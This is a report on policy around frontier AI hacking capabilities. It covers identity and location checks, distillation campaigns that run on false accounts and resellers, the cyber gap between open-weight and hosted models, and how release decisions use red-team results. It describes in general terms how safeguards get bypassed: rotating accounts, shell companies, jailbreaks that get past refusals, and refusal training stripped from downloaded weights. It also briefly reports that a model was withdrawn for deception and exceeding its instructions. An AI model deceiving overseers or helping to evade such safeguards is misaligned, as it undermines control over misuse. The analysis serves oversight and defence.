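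Checking employers is more practical than checking individual users. The regulations already let some foreign companies share controlled technology with staff of other nationalities if the companies screen those staff for significant contacts in countries under a US arms embargo and keep the records for at least five years. Under the regulations, nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access". The government took a similar approach when it allowed Mythos 5 back for approved American organisations and let their foreign employees use it too. This works for a list of a hundred or so organisations, but not for a consumer app whose users have no employer to vouch for them.

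### How excluded users get in

People a developer has excluded can route their traffic through another country, buy access from a reseller, use stolen credentials, or reach the model through a cloud service or another company's product. The best evidence of how often this works comes from accusations that Chinese AI companies copied American models through distillation. In February, Anthropic accused three such companies of using thousands of false accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026), and it has since reported several larger or newer campaigns.

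| Companies accused | Period | False accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million |
| Moonshot AI | Ten days, reported in September 2026 | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 |

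Bans barely slowed these groups. According to Just Security, one reseller network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once, and such networks replaced banned accounts within hours. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to another group of accounts. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July.

The figures for Alibaba's spring campaign also show why false accounts are hard to spot one by one. The accounts averaged no more than about 1,150 exchanges each, or 26 a day over the 45 days, which a busy programmer could easily send.

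The US government agrees with much of this account. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models on a large scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) describes how the companies got around geographic limits with false accounts, cloud providers and resellers, and switched routes automatically when a developer blocked one. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". They were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, saying only that it was likely aware of the campaigns. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development,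 and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

This is evidence about copying, but the same resellers also serve other customers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), drawing on Zilan Qian's work for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a market where students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China buy access. Its sellers can get past network, phone, card and even live identity checks. Anthropic says many of the cases in its September report, including a network of fake dating apps, relied on resellers based in China.

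Some people get past the restrictions without knowing it. Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek did the same with requests from someone handling data for a Russian defence agency. Neither customer had signed up for Claude, so Anthropic could not check their identity at sign-up.

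Anthropic's ownership rule has a similar weakness, because a developer can apply a 50% threshold only to owners it can find. According to Anthropic, MiniMax ran a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax.

Restricting access to a short list of known customers seems to work better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it offers to the general public.

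### What a usage policy can do to someone abroad

A usage policy is part of a contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers and their users to follow both the usage policy and the rules on supported regions. If a company in Madrid breaks those terms, Anthropic could in principle sue it. But someone who buys access from a reseller may have no contract with Anthropic, and someone who steals an API key has none.

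In practice, the main penalty is losing the account. When Anthropic sees signs that someone is using Claude from an unsupported country, it can demand identification and ban anyone who doesn't provide it. It also tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together. It shares technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, which may help OpenAI or Google recognise a group that has lost its Claude accounts.

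The September advisory also suggests subtly changing the answers a suspected copier receives, without telling them. This could ruin the data they are collecting, and they might not notice for weeks. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A ban is fairer in this respect because the customer can appeal.

Only governments can impose tougher penalties. Breaking a usage policy is not usually a crime in itself, although hacking is one in most countries. American prosecutors can charge someone in Russia, but the United States can't arrest that person unless they travel abroad or another country hands them over. Export investigators may also work abroad, but under the regulations they must follow the host country's laws as far as possible.

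Police can achieve a lot when states cooperate. Uren's newsletter reports that Europol and agencies from six countries took down 326 servers and 142 domains in an operation against two criminal malware services. But Uren sees little that Britain can do about the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. The New York Times attributed the attack to Russian hackers, and Russia is already under heavy sanctions.

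Large companies have more to lose than criminals do. Anthropic told US lawmakers that Alibaba is listed in New York and does business in the United States, so the US government could penalise it directly. But the government may not want to, since Uren notes that it planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist in June but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

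### Whether imperfect checks are still worth having

A check on users' location or nationality may be worth having even if determined people can evade it. It stops people who won't go to that trouble. Those who do evade it have to find someone selling an account and risk losing that account, and they may leave evidence behind.

There is good evidence that users who evade location rules leave traces. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and it traced some of the accounts to specific researchers at the company. It linked another campaign to Moonshot partly because details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Without location rules, these companies could have bought access openly, and Anthropic would have had much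 less reason to investigate them.

However, developers' success in catching companies that copy their models is weak evidence that they would catch a careful hacker who uses the same resellers. Copying a model requires millions of answers, which is enough to reveal a pattern, while a hacker may need only one account and a few hundred requests.

Location limits evidently haven't made access expensive. Uren reports that some Chinese users pay 70% to 90% less than the official price for Claude. Resellers keep prices low partly by selling records of their customers' conversations, and some charge for a leading model while secretly supplying a cheaper one. Using a reseller has a drawback for a spy agency, which would be giving a stranger a record of its targets, though a less careful criminal might not mind.

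According to ASIS International, a House Foreign Affairs Committee investigation found that Chinese users kept their access through resellers and other intermediaries after American developers tightened their rules.

In one case, classifiers protected a model's hacking abilities after location limits had failed. Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, got past Anthropic's location limits and tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, which it wanted most. Anthropic says that its cyber safeguards interfered so much that Zhipu gave up, and that its staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. This is Anthropic's own account, and copying requires far more answers than a single attack does, so a hacker might have kept trying. The case still suggests that developers should treat location checks as an early filter and a source of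 evidence, and rely on other safeguards to block dangerous requests.

### What it would cost to check everyone's identity

Anthropic currently asks for identification only in certain cases, such as when someone wants to use particular features or an account looks suspicious. Asking everyone would make false accounts more expensive, but it would also affect a very large number of honest people.

No developer has published how many users it would lose by requiring identification, so any estimate depends on assumptions. If 200 million people use a model, and 5% of them refuse to show identification, lack an accepted document or fail the check by mistake, 10 million people lose access. If the check also stops 1,000 attackers, the developer loses 10,000 honest users for every attacker it stops. At a 1% loss, it would lose 2,000 per attacker. As with a classifier's false positives, whether the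 check is worthwhile depends on how much damage those attackers would have done and how many of them would go to a reseller instead.

The harm to privacy may be even greater. Checking every user's identity would give Anthropic's contractor, Persona, perhaps 200 million identity documents, which would attract thieves. Anthropic can view the records when necessary, for instance to decide an appeal. Universal checks would also attach a legal name to accounts that people use to ask about their health, marriages or governments. Anthropic says it won't share the data beyond its fraud prevention partners unless the law requires it, but that may not reassure a journalist abroad. Even the limited checks announced in April worried some users, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*.

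Some age checks already use a less intrusive design. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, an outside company, Yoti, deletes a user's documents as soon as it has checked them and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. A similar service could read a passport and report only whether its holder may use a model. But deleting the documents would remove evidence that investigators might need, and the check wouldn't show who was using the account a month later.

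It makes more sense to require identification for the most dangerous abilities, as the vetted access programmes do, than for everyday use, because far fewer people have to hand over their documents and those who do get access to valuable abilities in return.

### The November rule on AI chips

In June, David Feith told senators that US chip controls let Chinese companies rent computing power in other countries. The US government has since tried to close this gap with a new rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule should prevent such arrangements from undermining the existing controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered,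 in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo.

The rule doesn't depend on citizenship. A Chinese engineer who works for a German carmaker doesn't trigger it, but an American who works for a Chinese group in Chicago can. Data centre operators therefore need to know who owns their customers, not the citizenship of each employee. Few customers rent large amounts of computing power, so an operator can investigate each one. Some chip exporters already have to arrange such checks. For certain sales to China, the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

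*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that controls can work for chips but not for models, because chips are heavy and come from a few manufacturers, while a model is a file that can cross a border in seconds. This is a good argument about open-weight models and stolen weights, but with a hosted model, only requests and answers cross the border. Chips can also be diverted, and the November rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of that risk.

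Whether access can be restricted depends more on how much a user needs than on whether the product is physical. A company training a leading model has to rent a great deal of computing power, which makes it easier to notice. Hacking takes much less, as Astra's cheap runs on AISI's hardest test network showed, so a rule that applies only to "significant" use would not cover an attacker who spent as little.

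## Whether other models give attackers the same help

An attacker who can't use any hosted model can still download an open-weight one and run it privately. If the open-weight model is as good at hacking, the safeguards on hosted models protect almost nobody while inconveniencing honest users. So far, open-weight models have trailed the best hosted ones at hacking by only a few months, and very little stops people from using them for attacks.

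### How AISI measured the gap

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched open-weight models with hosted models that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. AISI tested Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, two Chinese models that were candidates for the strongest open-weight model for hacking at the time.

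One part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw or taking a compiled program apart. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones suited to a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

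The other part used cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview had completed in April. GLM-5.2 got to around step 11, about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. A model may also stall because it can't sustain a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step.

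AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on both parts together. In earlier internal tests, it had found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly shorter. It also warns that the result doesn't predict how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which both made unusually large advances in April.

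The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could try about 70 times with V4-Pro, which partly makes up for V4-Pro being weaker.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, with the weights to follow by July 27. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities on July 23. CAISI (2026) says it is well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2.

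On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The difference was greatest for the most serious result, an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models produced such an exploit for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 produced none.

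On The Last Ones, Kimi K3, an open model, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview first did so about three months earlier, and the best hosted models now succeed six or seven times in ten. Open models therefore look further behind when measured by reliable success than by first success.

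The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind. If Moonshot trained it partly on American models' answers, classifiers that blocked answers about hacking would also have kept those answers out of its training data. Neither institute endorsed this hypothesis, but it fits Anthropic's account of Zhipu AI giving up on copying Fable's hacking skills. If the hypothesis is right, safeguards on hosted models also slow the development of open models that might replace them.

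### Newer estimates

Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 in August after training it specifically to find flaws. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open-weight models on an index of cyber abilities kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. On that index, it matches the best hosted models of six to seven months earlier. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

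In its latest comparison, from December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 performed comparably on three new ranges, and concluded that the gap had broadly held. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the scores. On a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither broke into Zero Energy. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but enough to show that their abilities are similar.

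| Source | Open-weight model | Hosted models at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, Epoch AI's index | GLM-5.3 | The best of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 5 months, counting to the release of Kimi's weights |

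These estimates agree fairly well, considering how much the tests differ. But models can differ more in ability than in the help an attacker can get from them. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the institutes switched off the American models' classifiers to measure their full abilities. AISI did the same with Mythos 5 in December, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. Ordinary customers face those classifiers, and someone who can't get past them may already do better with a weaker model that never refuses. The gap in ability therefore matters most to attackers who have a working jailbreak or a stolen vetted account.

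### Why developers can't enforce safeguards on downloaded weights

Classifiers, monitoring and account bans stop working once someone runs a downloaded copy of a model in private. Refusal training stays in the weights, but AISI says people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. The developer also can't fix a weakness in copies people already have, whereas Anthropic could fix one in Fable 5 by adding a classifier.

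*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), an academic paper, says many standard safeguards fail because of this loss of control. It recommends that regulators evaluate and control specific high-risk abilities instead of whole models.

Zhipu AI's handling of GLM-5.3 shows how little time a developer has to control access to a model before publishing its weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave access only to selected security partners during that time. Baptista and Chen report that it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. This temporary arrangement resembled the vetted access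 schemes of OpenAI and Anthropic. Once Zhipu AI published the weights, the screening and monitoring protected only those copies whose operators chose to use them.

### What testers found about refusals

Government testers have mostly found that Chinese open-weight models refuse people who announce a crime, and help people who simply ask for the work.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed public test. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers with the refusal training intact, and sent it 30 requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, without an openly malicious purpose, it never refused in up to 300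 turns. Karne found a similar weakness in other models' refusals, and Claude showed it with the Iranian malware developer, so the weakness is not limited to Chinese models. American hosted models differ in having a classifier behind the refusals.

CAISI says its results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tested only what prompting could achieve.

The other results point the same way:

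| Model | Tester | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Occasional refusals, which did not hold up the tests |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | Safeguards did not prevent attempts at exploit writing or attacks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | No refusals on any cyber task |

AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so they presumably tested a version that Moonshot could still have screened. Open weights therefore can't fully explain the lack of resistance. Moonshot either had no effective cyber screening or had set it to allow this kind of work.

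Zhipu AI says it added safeguards to GLM-5.3, but *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI and accuses it of copying Claude, so an outside replication would be stronger evidence. Epoch AI's experience gives the finding some support. When its researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack a browser in an experiment, no provider, including Zhipu AI, blocked the work.

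### When the foreign users are American

For the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and Moonshot, users in America and Europe are foreign. On their hosted services, the two companies can use the same safeguards as OpenAI and Anthropic, and they face the same difficulty getting anyone abroad arrested.

Once a model's weights have been downloaded, it hardly matters where the user lives, because Zhipu AI has no more control over a copy in Beijing than over one in Boston. Its licence doesn't help either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets people use, change and resell software with almost no conditions. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A developer can in principle sue a known American company for breaking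 the terms of such a licence, but it can't sue a hacker it can't identify.

That hacker has more to fear from the police in his own country than from the developer. If an American uses GLM-5.3 to attack an American hospital, the FBI can arrest him, whatever Zhipu AI knows or wants. But investigators couldn't ask the developer for his conversations, as they could with a hosted model, because the developer would have no record of them.

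Many legitimate foreign users are large companies. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on how widely American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models. The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* cites Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The companies like these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs consider the models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

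Those proposals might keep the companies from depending on Chinese suppliers, but they would not stop hackers, because federal contracting rules don't apply to them. Strong American open models would also give attackers another option. Persuading one Chinese company to stop publishing weights would not be enough either, because at least seven Chinese developers release capable open-weight systems, according to *Red Lines* (2026).

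The lack of supervision is also why some defenders, such as Hugging Face, want these models. Zhipu AI itself argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them.

### Whether a few months is long enough

AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Those with the strongest hosted models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Anthropic gives the same reason for Project Glasswing. The approach works only if the hosted models' safeguards hold until open models catch up, and if defenders install the fixes on the machines that need them.

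How much protection that gives depends on how quickly people install repairs. As an invented example, suppose defenders fix a flaw on the day a new hosted model finds it, and an open model can exploit it four or seven months later. If half of the remaining machines get the repair in each period, the share still exposed would be:

| Half of the remaining machines repaired every | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
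|---|---|---|
| Month | 6% | 1% |
| 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

A gap of this length could prevent most of the damage to software that updates itself, but it would prevent much less of the damage to factory equipment that an engineer has to take offline to update. In Anthropic's experience, checking and repairing flaws takes longer than finding them, so the exposed shares could well be higher than in the table.

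Published fixes can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. It broke into all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. Each successful attack took at most 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work in total. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. A head start of several months in finding flaws can therefore shrink to a few days once defenders publish a fix, even for software that updates every week.

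Critics of safeguards say the gap is too short to matter. That is true if repairs usually take longer than the gap, or if attackers can do what they want with a slightly older model. Many attackers clearly can, including most of those in Anthropic's September report, who relied on familiar methods. Attackers also have other sources of help. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can find many of the same flaws without Mythos, and that a security company, Aisle, says its own system beat Mythos in several tests.

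But many attackers kept using Claude throughout the period Anthropic's report covers, at the risk of losing their accounts, which suggests that open models aren't a complete substitute. Some were using stolen keys, so Claude cost them nothing, and Anthropic can't see the attackers who had already left. Still, the extortionist who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model evidently didn't think an open model would be good enough.

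Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, doubts that the stakes are as high as either side assumes. He argued in the autumn that even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", because GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little seemed to have changed. A wave of critical flaw disclosures followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He expects more incidents and expensive repairs rather than a sudden collapse, partly because an exploit is only one step in an attack. The evidence so far covers only a few months. Britain's NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, shortly after GLM-5.3's weights came out. But GPT-6 Astra also went on sale that month, so the timing alone can't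 show which models the attackers used.

### GLM-5.2 and the June order

Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, according to CAISI, four days after the US government cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To critics, the order seemed to block one source of hacking help while leaving another available. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as rivalling Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in its ability to work as an agent, at roughly half the running cost.

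CAISI later measured a clear gap in hacking ability. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. (The Kimi K3 assessment gives 24% for GLM-5.2.) GLM-5.2 therefore gave foreigners roughly the abilities of Opus 4.6, a model from February, with no one monitoring their use, but it didn't replace what the order took away.

Whether the order achieved anything depends on which abilities the government wanted to restrict. If the target was the behaviour described in Amazon's report, the order achieved nothing, because weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, did the same in Anthropic's retests. The order could have done more if the target was the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, which no open-weight model matched on AISI's ranges until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. If the government had kept the order in force, it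 could have denied foreign attackers that level of ability for about five months at most.

The same reasoning applies to the hosted models now on sale. If one blocks a task that Kimi K3.1 Pro can do, an attacker may just switch to Kimi, which cost about $42 per successful attack in AISI's tests. No open-weight model has yet shown the skills that GPT-6.2 Astra used to break into Zero Energy, so blocking those skills does keep them from an attacker. According to Martin, the NCSC thinks open-weight models are likely to match today's best hosted models in 2027.

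## What red-team results should decide about a release

In April 2026, AISI's experts broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI released the model after repairs that AISI couldn't check. In June, the US government forced Fable 5 off the market over a finding that weaker models could also reproduce. The test results alone would have suggested the opposite decisions. Developers and officials also consider how dangerous the model behind the safeguards is, but they have no agreed way to weigh that against the test results.

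### Three releases and a withdrawal

| Decision | Who made it | Main evidence | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for selected partners only, April | Anthropic | The model's hacking ability | General release needs highly robust safeguards, which no developer had built |
| GPT-5.5 on general sale, April | OpenAI | A universal jailbreak, an unverified repair and other red-team tests | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risks |
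| Fable 5 on general sale, June | Anthropic, with government approval by its own account | Thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak | Jailbreaks must be narrow or very expensive |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5, June | The Commerce Department | Amazon's report, and possibly other findings | Never published |

The decision on Mythos Preview is the easiest to defend. The model had completed an attack that no earlier model could, and Anthropic didn't think anyone's safeguards were good enough for such a model to go on general sale. Jailbreak tests mattered little because Anthropic was relying on its choice of customers to prevent misuse.

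Anthropic's quick change of mind is harder to understand. On June 2 it still said that nobody had built good enough safeguards, and on June 9 it launched Fable 5. Anthropic says it moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch, doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. They must have nearly finished the work by June 2. Either the last week of testing was unusually persuasive, or Anthropic accepted weaker safeguards for Fable 5 than its June 2 statement implied it would.

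OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judged GPT-5.5's safeguards sufficient. The group had good results from the company's outside red-teamers, but AISI's copy of the repaired version was wrongly configured, and OpenAI doesn't explain why it didn't wait for another test. AISI had already developed the attack, so rerunning it on a correct copy would probably have taken about a day. A fresh attempt to break the repaired version would have taken longer but been more informative.

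OpenAI consulted a council of outside cybersecurity advisers, mainly about where the safeguards might obstruct defenders. The council recommended leaving much authorised research open to everyone if it stayed within a user's own systems, open-source code or a laboratory. This advice is useful for avoiding false positives, but OpenAI can't judge from it whether an attacker could get past the safeguards.

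Anthropic had a better result for Fable 5, with no universal jailbreak found, but that proves less than it seems to. Suppose testers would find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of one per 1,000 hours. They would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. Finding none in that time is therefore good evidence against higher rates, but not enough to confidently rule out this one. At the same rate, 200 equally skilled attackers working five hours each would find one on average, and a popular model could easily attract that many. Real testers differ a great deal in skill, so a few days of testing by AISI may be more informative than hundreds of hours in a public contest.

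The government had some reason to worry more about Fable than about GPT-5.5, because the model behind Fable's safeguards was better at hacking. A developer can reasonably accept weaker safeguards on a weaker model. But neither the companies nor the government said how much weaker the safeguards could be, so outsiders can't check whether they applied the same rule to both models.

### From a capability threshold to a release

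Large developers publish their rules for release decisions in documents called frontier AI frameworks. They choose a dangerous ability as a threshold, test whether a new model has reached it and, if it has, add safeguards before release. Someone then has to judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026:

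| Company | Ability that calls for more scrutiny or stronger safeguards |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |
| Anthropic | Significantly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Breaking into a well-protected company network automatically, or exploiting critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them |
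| Microsoft, "High" level | Giving attackers of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly destructive attacks |
| OpenAI, "High" level | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |

A model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Amazon assesses what a person with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking could do with the model's help, while Meta assesses what the model can do automatically. The forum recommends using several kinds of evidence to decide, such as whether the model can find an unknown flaw, write complex malware or attack a hardened target by itself. It says nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough.

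The forum gives developers even less guidance on whether safeguards are sufficient. It lists possible measures without recommending any particular set, and says that researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new kinds of attack. A company can therefore have a framework that specifies when it needs safeguards but not how many hours they should withstand an expert's attacks.

OpenAI has published more than most developers about who makes that judgement. Its *Preparedness Framework* says that staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group then reads both, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model. Under the framework, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. For a model at the "Critical" level, such as GPT-6 Astra, the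 company also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to sell the model.

All of these people work for OpenAI or sit on its board, and outsiders have questioned how much influence its specialists have. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July the company broke up the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

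### OpenAI's safety reviews and safety cases

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out reviews for each step as a model moves from research to staff use and then to customers. At each step, reviewers must assess both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence falls short, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

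Before staff can use a new model for ordinary work, OpenAI adds the cyber classifiers the public version will have, to see how they behave in real use. Before a public release, it attacks the safeguards again with an automated system and reviews the alerts from the period of staff use. It also sends its most capable models to outside testers. After the release, AI agents and human reviewers look for misuse across several accounts at once. If any safeguard fails, OpenAI says it will investigate even if nobody was harmed.

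OpenAI wants to support some of these decisions with *safety cases*. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power. The company calls this an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability can bring unexpected behaviour. Its first guidelines cover training models rather than selling them.

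A safety case would still be a good way to decide on a release. OpenAI's main claim for Astra could be that malicious customers can't use it to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems. To support this, OpenAI would have to show that its classifiers recognise such requests, that defeating them takes more effort than most attackers can put in, and that reviewers would notice a successful attacker in time. Each claim would need its own test. If OpenAI had written a case like this for GPT-5.5, AISI's missing retest would have been an obvious gap in the argument.

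In September, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, over results showing that the model was more prone than earlier ones to deception and to exceeding its instructions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for this but argues that a private business shouldn't decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The results concerned the model's own conduct rather than whether customers could misuse it, but Jackson's objection applies equally to both.

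OpenAI has since brought in outside assessors to work on site, as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November. They come from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study AI models, and evaluate OpenAI's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This should make it harder for OpenAI to overlook a weakness, although the company still makes the final decision on a release.

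### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

A framework helps a developer decide before a release, but people keep finding jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, is meant to give companies and governments a common way of judging them. Anthropic grades each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score | What earns a zero |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Results that match or greatly speed up an expert's work | Nothing beyond what attackers can already get elsewhere |
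| Breadth | One technique that works on many targets or kinds of attack | A technique that works on only one flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work, and the user needs little skill with AI | No definition in Anthropic's description |
| Discoverability | A technique that is public or very easy to find | A technique that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted tester keeps secret |

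Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. A jailbreak that produces expert-level hacking work but succeeds only for someone very good at manipulating AI models would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation. If a technique produces many wrong answers and only an expert can pick out the right ones, its capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs hacking expertise.

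Anthropic adds up the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels:

| Level | Name |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or informational |
| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
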